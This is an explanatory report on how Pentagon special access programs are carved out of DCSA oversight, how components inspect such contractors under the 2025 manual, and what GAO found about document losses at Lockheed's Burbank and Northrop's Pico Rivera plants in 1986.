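Suppose that the Air Force hires an invented company, Larkfield Systems, to analyze radar tests of a new aircraft. The program is acknowledged, and the Air Force has carved it out. Larkfield's engineers do the special access work in room 210 of the company's plant. The contract also requires some ordinary Secret reports, which they keep in room 104. The main entries would look like this:

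| Item | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, clearance required | Top Secret | This is the highest level of information in the contract. The official does not write "special access" here. |
| 1b, storage at the company | Top Secret | Larkfield keeps the material in its own building. |
| 2a, prime contract number | The Air Force's contract number | The government is hiring Larkfield directly. |
| 3a, original | Date of signature | This date stays the same on later revisions. |
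| 6a to 6c, contractor | Larkfield's name, address and company code, and DCSA's local field office | DCSA still oversees the facility clearance. |
| 8, place of work | Same as item 6a | All the classified work takes place at the plant. |
| 9, description | "Analysis of aircraft test data" | The description must be unclassified. |
| 10f, special access information | Checked | This makes items 14 and 15 necessary. |
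| 11c, receive, store and generate classified material | Checked | Larkfield receives test data and writes classified reports. |
| 13, security guidance | "Collateral Secret reports remain under DCSA. See the addendum for special access guidance." | One contract now has two inspectors, and the note separates their work. |
| 14, additional requirements | Yes: DoD Manual 5205.07 and the classified addendum | These rules go beyond the ordinary operating manual. |
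| 15, inspections | Yes: the designated Air Force office, with its contact details, inspects all special access work under this contract. | This is the carve-out. |
| 17, certification | Contracting officer's signature | The signature certifies the form. |
| 18, distribution | Larkfield's security officer, DCSA, the contracting office and the Air Force inspection office | DCSA must get a copy even though it will not inspect room 210. |

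The entry in item 15 refers to the special access work without giving a room number, so it would still be correct if the engineers moved to room 215. The notice to DCSA needs the room number so that inspectors know which room to skip, and the Air Force would have to update it after the move.

If the program were unacknowledged, the whole form might be classified. The 2024 instruction sends such forms to "the appropriate cognizant security office", which after a carve-out would presumably be the Air Force's. But the form's instructions still require a copy for DCSA through suitable channels. The two rules are hard to reconcile, and in practice DCSA might receive little more than a notice that room 210 is off limits.

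### Subcontractors

Suppose Larkfield wants a smaller company, Tarn Software, to write code that sorts the test data. The carve-out does not pass to Tarn automatically. Larkfield must prepare a new DD Form 254 for the subcontract, with its own item 15. If Tarn hires a third company, Tarn must prepare another.

Under the 2025 manual, Larkfield's security officer must send the PSO a data sheet on Tarn, the reason for considering it and a proposed form before Larkfield tells Tarn about the aircraft. Until the PSO approves, Larkfield may discuss only matters of general interest, without revealing which agency is involved or what the work is. The PSO also reviews the form before Larkfield releases it, and Tarn must sign it. Like any company with special access, Tarn needs a facility clearance too.

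Larkfield may not add its own security rules without the government's approval. If it requires more than the manual does, the PSO reports this to the component's central office, and Larkfield's manager must sign a memorandum proposing a correction. Extra rules cost money, and a prime contractor can pass much of that cost on to the government.

It is less clear who inspects Tarn. According to the manual's glossary, a government official inspects a prime contractor, but a representative of the prime contractor inspects a subcontractor. In 1985 the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices had criticized special access programs for relying on prime contractors in this way. The 2024 instruction, however, makes the component's designated office responsible for oversight on all contracts that require special access, which presumably include subcontracts.

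The two provisions are compatible if Larkfield visits Tarn and the Air Force office remains responsible for the result, but this is an inference. If Larkfield is to make the visits, Tarn's item 15 should say so and name the Air Force office that will receive the findings.

### Special access information in a company's own research

Companies also pay for research themselves, usually hoping to sell the result to the government later. Larkfield's engineers might realize that the Air Force's test data would help them design a better sensor, which nobody has ordered. Without a contract for the sensor, there is no DD Form 254 and therefore no item 15 to assign an inspector.

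In this case, the 2025 manual requires a document that takes the place of a contract. Larkfield first needs specific written permission from both the contracting officer and the government official who manages the program. These officials then draw up a document that establishes a relationship between the government and the company, such as a letter of authority or a bailment agreement (a loan of government property). They attach a DD Form 254 to this document, process it in the usual way, and give Larkfield the guidance it needs to classify its results. The same rules apply if Larkfield hires a subcontractor for the research.

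Inspectors can then examine the research in the same way as work under a contract, but the two officials decide whether Larkfield may use the data for a sensor.

When the research ends, Larkfield must account for all its special access material and return it, dispose of it or ask to keep it. It may keep only what the contracting officer authorizes in writing. This is stricter than the rule for ordinary classified (collateral) contracts, under which a company may generally keep material for two years after the work ends. A security officer used to collateral contracts could easily apply the two-year rule by mistake.

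### Rooms with no inspector, or two

In 1982 GAO found carve-outs where the central inspectors had stopped coming and nobody had replaced them. The current rules could let this happen again in several ways, and could also lead two offices to inspect the same work by mistake. Except for the first, the errors below are inferred from the rules, and how often they occur is unknown.

| Error | Inspectors left | How to spot it |
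|---|---|---|
| The component tells DCSA to stop before the new office is ready. | None | Compare the date of the notice with the date of the new office's first inspection. |
| The official checks item 10f but leaves item 15 blank, and the component has told DCSA to stay away. | None | Search for forms with 10f checked, 15 blank and no note in item 13 that DCSA keeps the work. |
| Item 15 names a new office, but the component never notifies DCSA. | Two | Ask DCSA which rooms on its schedule contain special access work. |
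| The company stores collateral documents in a carved-out room, and DCSA's notice covers the whole room. | None for the collateral documents | Check the storage locations on the company's list of collateral documents. |
| The prime contractor and the component each expect the other to inspect a subcontractor. | None | Ask the subcontractor who signed its last inspection report. |
| Two components use the same room, and each sends its own inspectors or relies on the other's. | Two or none | Look for shared rooms without a written agreement on their use. |
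| A company uses special access data in its own research without a separate form. | None for the research | Match the data in research projects against written permissions. |
| A contract ends, but the company keeps some of the material. | None | Look for material without a current contract or a final DD Form 254. |

A missing inspector is harder to notice than a duplicate one. Having two inspectors wastes time and can produce contradictory orders, but someone will notice when both turn up. A company with no inspector may think it is between inspections, and few security officers will call the Pentagon to ask why nobody has come.

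The surest check would be to compare three lists: the accredited special access rooms at contractors, the offices named in item 15 and the areas that components have told DCSA to leave alone. Any room missing from one or two of the lists needs an explanation. The Pentagon's central office is best placed to make the comparison because the 2024 directive already has it keep the single authoritative record of accredited special access facilities and report on them every year by contractor location. It can also see unacknowledged programs, which may not be visible to DCSA or in the shared contract database. The directive does not require this comparison, but the central office would be wise to make it before July 2029, while DCSA still has inspectors with access who could fill a gap.

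## Inspecting a carved-out contractor

When DCSA does not inspect a contractor's special access work, that work comes under Section 8 of the Department of Defense's 2025 security manual. The company must inspect itself every year, and the component's inspectors must visit at least every two years. By comparison, the Pentagon required inspections twice a year in 1986, and DCSA's baseline for companies that may hold classified material is once a year. The offices that replace DCSA must also match the operating manual's inspection frequency, so a component that inspects only every two years may be doing too little.

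### Who inspects

The component's special access central office (SAPCO) is in charge of inspections. It appoints the inspectors and decides how many to send and what skills they need. It also appoints a security director, who runs security for all the component's special access programs and oversees their program security officers (PSOs).

The PSO does most of the work and is responsible full-time for the security of particular programs. Some PSOs instead cover a geographical area or a single organization, and make sure that the sites there follow the manual and each program's own guidance. A program security manager ranks above the PSOs and can do their job, so the inspection rules usually name both.

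The PSO shapes how a contractor protects the program long before an inspection. He or she approves the company's choice of security officer, reviews its written procedures and recommends whether each nominated employee should get access. The PSO and the official who authorizes the company's classified computers jointly approve changes that could affect the computers' security. Once a year the PSO checks that each special access room has been properly inspected, which includes evaluating the paperwork from the company's self-inspection.

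The company's own inspector is its contractor special access security officer. The program manager nominates an officer for each location, subject to the PSO's approval. The officer writes the procedures, trains the staff and must routinely be present where the work is done.

### The Air Force's inspectors

The Air Force relies on its Office of Special Investigations (OSI), which investigates crimes and conducts counterintelligence. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Security Enterprise Governance* (2025), a policy directive that also covers the Space Force, the SAPCO implements carve-outs. The Inspector General then provides security services to the contractors through OSI's Office of Special Projects and inspects the contractors in coordination with that office and the SAPCO. In the invented contract with Larkfield Systems, item 15 of DD Form 254 would presumably name the Office of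 Special Projects.

The directive makes these services conditional on the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense approving a carve-out. It dates from July 2025, ten months after the Pentagon ordered an end to DCSA's oversight of special access contracts, which suggests that the Air Force did not regard that order as blanket approval for carve-outs. But the drafters may have copied the condition from an older directive whose security rules this one absorbed.

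OSI has had this role for years. A U.S. Air Force web page archived in 2012 described eight OSI regions. Seven served major commands, and the eighth provided counterintelligence and security management for special access programs under the Office of the Secretary of the Air Force. OSI's staff reported to OSI headquarters instead of to the commands they served, an arrangement meant to keep their investigations unbiased.

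The Air Force inspects its own offices differently. Major commands inspect the units below them. The special investigations directorate and the Office of Special Projects inspect headquarters offices that manage special access programs, according to *IGX*, the Air Force Inspector General's web page about the directorate. A vacancy notice on ClearanceJobs describes a chief inspector for special access inspections across the department, who advises the Inspector General and the Secretary. A notice on FreshGovJobs, apparently for the same job, mentions headquarters and the commands but not contractors.

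The Office of Special Projects also employs a senior cybersecurity adviser. USAJOBS's *IT Program Manager (INFOSEC/PLCYPLN)* (2025) advertised the post in November 2025. The adviser must pass an OSI background investigation, take a polygraph at least every five years and be able to direct a team of contractors that works on computer security for the Air Force's special access programs. It is unclear whether members of that team help inspect other contractors.

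The Army and the Navy do not have to copy this arrangement, because the 2025 manual lets each SAPCO appoint its own inspectors and does not require them to belong to an investigative agency. An Army or Navy inspector could work directly for the SAPCO, but would then be less separate from the programs than an OSI agent is. If the Army still leaves much of this work to DCSA, as it did from 1987, it will also have to find more inspectors by July 2029.

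### Self-inspections and outside inspections

The contractor's security officer must inspect each special access room at least once a year, using the same checklist as the government's inspectors. The security officer records the deficiencies and a plan to correct them, gets company management to approve the plan, and sends the results to the PSO within 30 days. The security officer then reports progress every 30 days until the PSO is satisfied. If the self-inspection reveals that someone has or may have lost or compromised special access information, the security officer must tell the PSO immediately.

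Self-inspections are inexpensive and can catch faults early, but the company knows its customer will read the results. The security officer also needs managers to approve the plan, and they may prefer a short list of faults. The company must keep the results until the next outside inspection, so the visiting team can compare them with its own findings. If several self-inspections had missed a serious fault, the team would have reason to doubt the security officer's work as well as the room's security.

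The manual provides for several kinds of visit by the government:

| Visit | When it takes place | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Core compliance inspection | At least every two years, on the orders of the SAPCO or PSO or at the company's request | Six core areas, plus topics that the Pentagon has singled out |
| General inspection | Whenever the SAPCO chooses, and always after an overall rating of unsatisfactory | Every area of security |
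| Re-inspection | Within 90 days of the final report | The areas that did badly |
| Unannounced inspection | Whenever the SAPCO or its designee chooses | The same as a core or general inspection |
| Staff assistance visit | When the PSO sees a need, the SAPCO orders it or the company asks for it | Advice and a review of documents, without a rating |

When several components have programs in the same room, their SAPCOs are supposed to inspect together as far as possible. A SAPCO that sends nobody must still accept the results. This spares the company repeated similar visits. It also partly addresses the concern that two components might each rely on the other to inspect a shared room, though one of them must still organize the inspection.

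The manual requires a representative of the prime contractor to attend and take part in every inspection of a subcontractor. Larkfield would have to send someone when inspectors visit Tarn Software, the small company that writes its sorting code. The rule suggests that government inspectors visit subcontractors, although the manual's glossary assigns those inspections to the prime contractor. Larkfield would learn about Tarn's faults first-hand, but Tarn's staff may be less frank in front of a customer who decides whether to hire them again.

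### What inspectors check

A Pentagon working group wrote the templates for special access security, and DCSA hosts them on its website along with the inspection checklist. According to DCSA's *Special Access Programs & Templates*, the agency cannot edit the templates, and questions should go to the SAPCO through the PSO. DCSA describes the page as a repository for a four-volume special access manual, but the 2025 manual replaced three of those volumes, so a security officer should ask the PSO whether a template is current before using it.

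The six core areas are security management, personnel vetting, accountability, physical security, cybersecurity and security education. Section 8 lists them without defining them, but other sections of the manual contain rules that an inspector can check. For each area, the table gives one of these rules and an invented failure to follow it in room 210, where Larkfield does its special access work.

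| Core area | A rule in the manual | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Security management | The company appoints its special access security officer in writing, and that person is routinely on site. | The officer covers four plants and visits this one once a month. |
| Personnel vetting | Officials approve each person's access before he or she joins the program. | An engineer attended a briefing two days before her approval came through. |
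| Accountability | The company tracks all Top Secret special access documents, storage media and equipment in an approved system. | A hard drive is in the safe but missing from the records. |
| Physical security | The visitor log shows each visitor's name, organization, citizenship, sponsor, purpose and times of arrival and departure. | A visitor wrote "Self" under organization, which the manual expressly forbids. |
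| Cybersecurity | The PSO and the official who authorized the computer system approve changes that could affect its security. | A technician connected a new printer without asking. |
| Security education | Everyone with access gets initial training and a yearly refresher. | Three engineers missed the refresher. |

Most of these checks compare a record with something an inspector can see or count. An inspector who knows little about radar can still notice an unlogged hard drive in a radar program, which weakens the Pentagon's old argument that only someone who knows the program can inspect it properly. Program knowledge would matter more in judging how much harm the missing record could do.

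The Pentagon's central office can add "special emphasis items" for inspectors throughout the department, based partly on trends that the components report. If several contractors had lost removable drives, for instance, the office could have every team look at them that year. Before a visit, inspectors must also study the main vulnerabilities created by the facility's location and the program's particular risks.

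None of the core areas concerns whether the work in the room is lawful or within the program's approved purpose. The closest an inspector comes is checking that the room displays instructions for reporting fraud, waste, abuse and corruption, as every special access room must. This check does not show whether anyone has something to report. Employees may report without telling their managers, but they must use the special channels that their component's security director provides, because the ordinary ones are not secure enough for these programs.

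### Ratings and shutdowns

| Rating | What the inspectors found | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Commendable | No deficiencies | Section 8 adds no special follow-up |
| Satisfactory | Effective security and no serious issues | A final report within 30 days, and the next inspection within 24 months |
| Marginal | Deficiencies that could compromise classified information if nobody corrects them | A final report within 30 days, and a re-inspection of the marginal areas within 90 days of its receipt |
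| Unsatisfactory | Deficiencies that would probably lead to a loss or compromise, or already have | Immediate notice to the SAPCO, a shutdown, a final report within 30 days and a further review within 90 days |

These ratings share names with DCSA's but do not always mean the same thing. DCSA can rate a company "commendable" despite minor faults, but on a special access inspection a single missing signature rules out that rating. A special access rating of "commendable" therefore means that either the facility had no faults or the inspectors were not thorough.

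The company must submit a 60-day corrective action plan within 30 days of receiving the final report. A company that takes the full 30 days to write the plan and 60 to carry it out will finish on the 90th day, the last day for a re-inspection. The PSO reviews progress every 30 days and decides when the company has done enough. After a marginal rating, the inspecting office may choose to re-inspect without visiting.

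Failing one core area or one special emphasis item is enough for an unsatisfactory rating, which brings an immediate shutdown of operations in the area that failed until the company fixes the problem. If the area is cybersecurity, the company can switch off the computers. Section 8 does not explain what to shut down if the company fails security education, but presumably the untrained employees stop work until they have had their training.

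A company that wants to keep working despite an unsatisfactory rating sends its request through the PSO to the SAPCO. A component can therefore stop work in a room the same day, whereas DCSA's strongest measures apply to the company's clearance. But the component's inspectors may take longer to return, since they have 90 days and DCSA has 30. The longer wait matters mainly if the SAPCO has allowed work to continue.

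The choice between marginal and unsatisfactory depends on how likely the inspector thinks a compromise is. If a former employee still knows the combination to a safe, a compromise is possible, and the rating would be marginal. If that employee left angry for a foreign competitor, the inspector might reasonably conclude that a compromise was likely and choose unsatisfactory. Only an unsatisfactory rating stops the work, so an inspector who wanted to be lenient with a program could help it most by choosing marginal in a borderline case.

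### A marginal rating at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield's last core compliance inspection ended on June 10, 2025. The next cycle might go as follows:

| Date in 2027 | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Larkfield's security officer completes the yearly self-inspection and finds that three engineers missed their refresher training. | One year after the last self-inspection |
| March 3 | Larkfield sends the PSO the results and a plan to train the engineers. | 30 days after the self-inspection |
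| April 2 | Larkfield reports that all three have taken the training, and the PSO closes the finding. | 30 days after the results |
| June 8 to 10 | An Air Force team carries out a core compliance inspection. | June 10, two years after the last one |
| July 1 | Larkfield receives the final report, with a marginal rating. | July 10, 30 days after the inspection |
| July 31 | Larkfield submits its 60-day corrective action plan. | 30 days after it received the report |
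| September 21 | The Air Force re-inspects the marginal area. | September 29, 90 days after Larkfield received the report |

In June the team counts 14 hard drives in the safe in room 210, but the records list only 12. Both extra drives contain Top Secret test data, and Larkfield has owned them for a week. Its written procedures let staff log new drives at the end of each month, and the PSO had reviewed those procedures without objecting.

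Nobody has lost anything, but if someone had taken one of the two drives home, Larkfield's records would not have shown it was missing. The fault could lead to a compromise if it continued, so the PSO rates accountability marginal. The other five areas are satisfactory, and work in the room goes on.

Larkfield's plan requires staff to log each drive before anyone uses it and to count all the drives every week. On September 21 the inspectors look only at accountability. They count the drives themselves, which confirms that Larkfield's records are accurate as well as complete. If they had only asked Larkfield to send the records, they could have confirmed only that the records were complete. Larkfield's next self-inspection is due by February 1, 2028, and its next core compliance inspection by June 10, 2029.

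If the records had listed 14 drives and the team had found 12, the rating should have been unsatisfactory. The SAPCO would have heard immediately and would have had 48 hours to report the problem to the Pentagon's central office. Larkfield would have had to stop handling the test data, or at least stop the work that depended on the drives, unless the SAPCO let it continue.

### How independent the inspector is

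The PSO in this example has a reason to go easy on Larkfield, because he or she accepted the procedure that caused the problem and a harsh report would lead others to ask why. Critics in the 1980s worried that inspectors were loyal to the program's sponsor. Here the inspector is also judging the results of his or her own advice. The DoD Office of Inspector General has also been concerned about the quality of these inspections, and set out to determine whether components carried them out effectively.

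The PSO probably sets the rating, though the Department of Defense's 2025 manual is not entirely clear. It gives the PSO or program security manager this task after any outside inspection, but its paragraph on unannounced inspections has the designated team chiefs "assign ratings". Perhaps team chiefs rate the unannounced inspections and PSOs rate the rest, or perhaps the chief proposes a rating that the PSO can change. It would be better for the team chief to set the rating if the chief came from another office, because he or she would have had no part in approving Larkfield's procedures.

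The SAPCO or its security director appoints PSOs, so an annoyed program manager cannot simply replace one. But the same manager plans and budgets for the program's security staff, so a PSO who stops work on the aircraft may later have to ask that manager for another assistant.

The component also handles requests to keep operating after an unsatisfactory rating. Section 8 sets no criteria for granting them, no time limit on the permission and no appeal outside the component. The SAPCO must tell the Pentagon's central office within 48 hours about security problems that may lead to a loss or compromise. That should cover whatever caused an unsatisfactory rating, so the Pentagon would learn of the problem, but Section 8 gives it no role in deciding whether the work continues.

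There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the SAPCO. If Larkfield's analysts are the ones who would notice that a test aircraft is unsafe to fly, a shutdown could endanger the pilot, and an outsider might not know this. The SAPCO can weigh that danger against the risk to the secrets. But it can also give the program's schedule too much weight, and without stated criteria it would be hard to tell afterward whether it had.

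The Air Force has reduced this conflict by using OSI, whose Office of Special Projects answers to the Inspector General instead of to the officials who buy aircraft. But the separation is incomplete. *PJ leader retires from OSI*, an Air Force Office of Special Investigations photo caption for a retirement ceremony that December, identifies Terry Phillips as both the top civilian in the Office of Special Projects and the special access security director for the Air and Space Forces. Under the present manual, a security director carries out security policy for the SAPCO and oversees its PSOs. Someone who held both jobs would be responsible for the policy and for inspecting how well it worked. It is unclear whether anyone holds both now.

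The SAPCO may have conflicts of interest of its own. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Director, Office of Competitive Activities* (2025), one headquarters office acts as the cognizant authority for the Air Force's special access programs. That office contains both the SAPCO and a directorate that manages the cost, schedule and performance of certain sensitive programs. If any of these are special access programs, the people who run them and the people who can shut them down work for the same director. The SAPCO also authorizes the networks that special access programs use and inspects the programs for computer vulnerabilities, so it may find weaknesses in systems it has approved.

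Of the manual's several safeguards against these conflicts, joint inspections are the most promising, because a Navy inspector has little reason to protect an Air Force program's reputation. The components write separate reports but share critical findings, so one would find it awkward to leave out a serious fault that the other had recorded. But this works only in rooms that the components share, and only if both send inspectors. If the Navy accepts the Air Force's results without attending, the Air Force's inspectors have more influence than if the Navy had not been involved.

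PSOs and their staff may also visit any of their special access rooms without notice, and the SAPCO can order a full inspection without warning. Surprise makes it harder for a company to tidy up before inspectors arrive, but it doesn't stop an inspector from rating the problems they find too leniently. The manual also sets no minimum number of surprise visits, so a component that preferred not to find problems could skip them.

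The last safeguard applies to the inspector: nobody may turn a compliance inspection into a staff assistance visit to keep unsatisfactory findings out of the formal record. The rule is so specific that someone had probably done this, or at least suggested it. It does not stop the PSO from making an assistance visit in May, having Larkfield correct its faults and then inspecting in June. This would help security by removing the faults sooner, but the rating would describe a facility that had just had help. The assistance report would go to the company's managers and security officer, with a copy to the SAPCO only for problems with computer systems.

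Components could do more without waiting for a new manual. The SAPCO chooses the inspection team, so the Air Force could ask a Navy inspector to lead the visit to Larkfield, and the PSO could agree in advance to adopt the team chief's rating. The drawback is that one more person would know about the aircraft.

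## Recognizing failed inspection: Lockheed and Northrop

In 1986 the Air Force had a security representative permanently stationed at Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California, where the company worked on a carved-out special access program. Lockheed still lost track of more than a thousand classified documents. A year later GAO examined another carved-out contract, at a Northrop plant in Pico Rivera, and found much better controls but hundreds of missing documents. The two cases show how document control fails when the Defense Investigative Service (DIS) does not inspect, and how much of the failure can be attributed to a carve-out.

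### The missing inventories at Burbank

Newspapers identified the Burbank program as a stealth fighter, but the Pentagon would not confirm it. The program's security guide required Lockheed to count all its Top Secret material at least once a year and a random 10 percent of all its classified material every 60 days. In February 1986 the Air Force's representative asked for the inventory reports from the previous 18 months, which should have covered about nine of the 60-day counts. According to GAO, Lockheed could not provide the reports. The company offered to count everything within 12 months, but the representative wanted it done sooner. Lockheed then assigned fewer than three full-time employees to the count.

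Around the same time, some Lockheed employees took their concerns to a House subcommittee chaired by Representative John Dingell of Michigan. In a June letter to Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, summarized in *Alleged security lapses at Lockheed to be probed* (Black, 1986), Dingell wrote that an internal Lockheed audit could not account for hundreds of documents, tapes and blueprints. He also alleged that someone had recently created records for documents supposedly destroyed long before, and that Lockheed had mistreated and reassigned two employees who raised the alarm. Lockheed denied punishing anyone. Weinberger ordered an investigation, and after the subcommittee became involved, Lockheed assigned 25 to 30 people to the inventory.

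On July 7 Dingell asked GAO to verify the inventory, and GAO had 17 days before it had to testify. Its staff reviewed records at Lockheed's master control station and at 17 of the plant's 53 document substations, and tested the records at six. The best-known figure in the case, 1,460 discrepancies, comes from Lockheed's own count, which Lockheed finished too late for GAO to check.

A discrepancy is a mismatch between the records and what someone finds on the shelf, and it does not necessarily mean that a document is lost. Lockheed had about 40,000 Secret and Top Secret items, so about 3.7 percent of them had discrepancies. By July 19 the company had finished investigating 235 and said it had accounted for 224:

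- 111 were at document substations.
- The Pentagon had removed 50 from the control system.
- Employees had destroyed 46 and reportedly had the receipts.
- Lockheed had transferred 17 out of the company.

That left 11. Lockheed believed that its employees had accidentally destroyed seven, and it could not find the other four.

The press often treated all the discrepancies as losses. Stars and Stripes' *1,000 stealth secrets may be lost* (1986) first stated that Lockheed had lost more than a thousand secret documents, but later gave the results for the first 235. That August, Dingell wrote that Lockheed had lost over 1,400. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (1987) put the number missing or out of accountability at over 1,500, which matches none of GAO's figures.

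At the July hearing, Lockheed's chairman, Lawrence Kitchen, admitted that the company had been lax but said there were no early signs that anyone outside had obtained the documents. A Pentagon spokesman pointed out that it was impossible to know without proper records. Material did leave the plant in one case, when an employee took plans of the aircraft home to impress his girlfriend, who reported him to the company, according to The Press' *Pentagon holds back 'stealth' progress cash* (1986).

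Donald Hicks, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, testified in August that there had been "a complete breakdown" of security. Los Angeles Times' *Secret Data Loss Brings Halt in Lockheed Funds* reported that the Pentagon would withhold a substantial part of its monthly payments for the program until it approved Lockheed's plan to correct the problems. Hicks also testified that Lockheed had been ordered not to bill the government for its internal investigation, according to Stars and Stripes' *Some payments to Lockheed held up* (1986). The amount withheld was classified, and the Pentagon had not released it by the end of December.

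Dingell complained that the Pentagon had known nothing about the problem until his subcommittee raised it in June. He was only partly right, because the representative at Burbank had discovered in February that the inventory reports were missing. The representative's superiors either did not hear about it or did not think it was urgent.

### One company with two sets of controls

Lockheed also had ordinary classified contracts, which DIS inspected twice a year. The company had designed its document controls for both kinds of work in basically the same way, but GAO found that they worked very differently:

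| | Ordinary classified contracts | Special access program |
|---|---|---|
| Government inspection of document controls | DIS, twice a year | No periodic inspections |
| Lockheed's own counts | All classified documents, before each DIS inspection | Required counts not done at most substations |
| What GAO relied on | Limited tests and interviews | Records at 17 substations, tests at six, and Lockheed's full inventory |
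| Result | Controls appeared to work | 1,460 discrepancies |

In interviews, staff who handled the ordinary documents said they routinely counted everything before a DIS inspection, and security staff said they took extra care not to give DIS a reason for a bad report. Much of the benefit of an inspection therefore came from preparing for it. Document clerks on the special access program had no inspection date to prepare for.

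GAO reported that the Air Force's representative did not continuously oversee the document system, partly because he was busy with physical security and personnel vetting, and partly because he had little experience in information security. Hicks acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *Missing Stealth Data Believed Not in Soviet Hands* that a single Defense Department employee oversaw security for the 10,000 to 12,000 people at the plant. DIS must have covered some of their work during its visits, but one person could hardly have covered the rest.

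Documents probably came last because a substation could skip a count without anyone noticing until a needed document was missing, while a delayed access decision would keep an engineer from starting work and draw a complaint that day. Pentagon officials told GAO that, with limited resources, they had concentrated on major problems. The program office did not periodically inspect the document system or require Lockheed to report the results of its self-inspections, so the representative's superiors had no routine way to notice what he had missed.

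### Whether regular inspections would have prevented it

GAO concluded that the decline "may not have occurred" if DIS had inspected the program twice a year. It also said it did not know whether Lockheed was typical.

The best evidence for GAO's conclusion is that the problem was easy to find. The representative found it by asking for reports that Lockheed should have had on file. An inspector who asked for the same reports every six months would have learned of the missing counts within six months of when they stopped. GAO's comparison of two systems inside Lockheed also supports the conclusion, because general carelessness at the company could not explain why its ordinary document controls worked.

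But the two kinds of work differed in other ways besides who inspected them. The Air Force had not chosen at random which contracts to keep from DIS, and this program would have strained any document system. It was growing, yet Lockheed had cut the resources for document control. The Pentagon had not required a document control system on these programs until 1980, so Lockheed had less practice with one. Government officials sometimes took documents away without Lockheed recording it. Secrecy probably also made it harder to add clerks, since each one needed special access. But Lockheed was itself at fault for not training its employees properly in document control.

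GAO also examined the special access documents more closely than the others. Lockheed counted all 40,000 special access documents, but GAO had time for only a few tests on the ordinary contracts. A full count of the ordinary documents would surely have found discrepancies too, though probably fewer, because clerks were already counting them twice a year.

A more basic weakness is that the comparison is between DIS inspections and almost none. After GAO's 1983 report, the Pentagon told its components to inspect their own carve-outs twice a year. GAO did not say when this rule took effect, so it may have come too late to prevent much of the damage at Burbank. In any case, the Lockheed example can't show that Air Force inspectors would have missed the problem if they had come every six months.

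DIS inspectors, unlike the representative, specialized in protecting information, and their schedule did not depend on how busy the program office was. A component could have matched both advantages by sending its own trained people on fixed dates. Regular inspections would very likely have caught the missing counts, but it is much less certain that DIS had to do the inspecting.

For a few weeks the Pentagon seemed ready to let DIS help inspect special access contracts. On August 7, the day GAO repeated its recommendation, Weinberger asked for a plan under which DIS would help inspect them. GAO later reported that the Pentagon dropped this plan when members of Congress introduced legislation on the subject. The resulting law, passed in October, ordered DIS to review how often and how well the Pentagon inspected all these contracts. It also let DIS inspect any of them after consulting the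 Secretary, unless he directed otherwise. But the Air Force and the Navy gave DIS little more to inspect.

DIS submitted an unclassified report on its review by the April 1, 1987, deadline. The report's findings would be better evidence than a comparison at one company, but GAO did not describe them in its reports on Northrop and Lockheed.

### Northrop's bomber plant

In August 1986 Pentagon officials told Dingell's subcommittee that Lockheed was an exception, but admitted they had not checked the document controls on any other secret program since the problems came to light. Dingell then asked GAO to examine Northrop's Advanced Systems Division in Pico Rivera, California, which was developing the B-2 stealth bomber.

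GAO reported that the plant had over 2.7 million classified documents in September 1986. About 2.5 million were Confidential, the lowest classification level. The rules did not require Northrop to keep individual records of these, so one might disappear without any sign that it had existed. The rest were Secret or Top Secret, and Northrop had to account for each one. There were about 225,000 of them at the end of August and 260,000 by the end of December.

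From 1983, when the plant opened, to the end of 1986, Northrop investigated 1,822 missing items:

| Outcome by December 31, 1986 | Items | Share of investigations | Per 1,000 Secret and Top Secret documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaccounted for | 780 | 43% | 3.0 |
| Recovered | 453 | 25% | 1.7 |
| Disposed of without proper records | 384 | 21% | 1.5 |
| Still under investigation | 205 | 11% | 0.8 |
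| Total | 1,822 | 100% | 7.0 |

The 780 lost documents were 0.3 percent of the 260,000 accountable documents. This rate is somewhat too high, because the losses built up over more than three years, during which Northrop also destroyed or sent away many documents. Dividing by all 2.7 million documents would give only 0.03 percent, but that total includes the Confidential documents, whose losses nobody recorded.

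GAO's own test gives a way to correct for this. Its staff randomly chose 385 of Northrop's document-tracking numbers. Northrop had assigned 251 of them to documents, and 123 of those documents were still at the plant. If the sample was representative, Northrop had registered roughly 530,000 documents since the plant opened, and about 0.15 percent of them were unaccounted for.

GAO found either the document or the right paperwork for all 251 items in its sample. At a loss rate of 0.15 percent, a sample of that size would contain no losses about two-thirds of the time, so GAO's result is consistent with 780 missing items. The result is hard to reconcile with a problem as large as Lockheed's, because if 3.7 percent of the documents on hand had been out of place, GAO would have had only about a 1 percent chance of finding all 123 in its sample.

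This plant was also under a carve-out. A resident government representative received Northrop's audit and inspection reports, got a monthly security briefing and periodically checked that selected documents were where they should be. In January 1986, at the request of the program's security officer, a DIS inspector joined the representative full-time and concentrated on document control and subcontractors. The Pentagon insisted that the inspector was there to help the Air Force's existing staff and that DIS was not responsible for the document system.

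The Northrop case therefore weakens the argument that a carved-out program needs DIS in charge of inspections. Northrop had set up its system three years before the DIS inspector arrived. Its security manager also reported directly to the head of the division, while Lockheed's security director reported to the human resources director. Unlike Lockheed, Northrop counted a substation's documents whenever the substation's operator changed. But the case supports GAO's broader point that someone has to check the documents regularly. The plant had both a DIS inspector and an attentive representative by the time GAO arrived, so the case can't show how well the representative would have done alone.

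The number of missing documents is also a poor guide to whether security is getting worse. Northrop opened about 34 investigations a month from January to August 1986 and 106 a month from September to December, but its holdings of accountable documents grew by only about 16 percent in those last four months. Investigations more likely increased because people looked harder, with Lockheed in the news and GAO's staff starting work in October.

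Many of the lost documents may have been thrown away. Some investigation reports suggested that employees had put Secret papers into containers for Confidential waste, which Northrop destroyed without recording each item. The Industrial Security Manual had three pages on destroying documents but only one sentence on these containers. It required companies to identify the containers clearly but not to check their contents. Northrop generally followed the rules, so an inspector who checked only for compliance would have missed the problem.

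In September 1986 Northrop began to screen this waste before destroying it. GAO recommended requiring such checks, but the Pentagon said that the manual was already adequate and that companies should train their employees. It later reversed its position. According to GAO, DIS proposed a change to the manual in August 1987, and the Pentagon issued the revised version in March 1989.

It is unclear how much harm any of these losses did. At the Pentagon's request, Northrop removed its damage assessments from the investigation reports before GAO saw them. Some items destroyed without records contained technical data and others were only lock combinations, but both count equally in the loss rates.

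### Lockheed a year later

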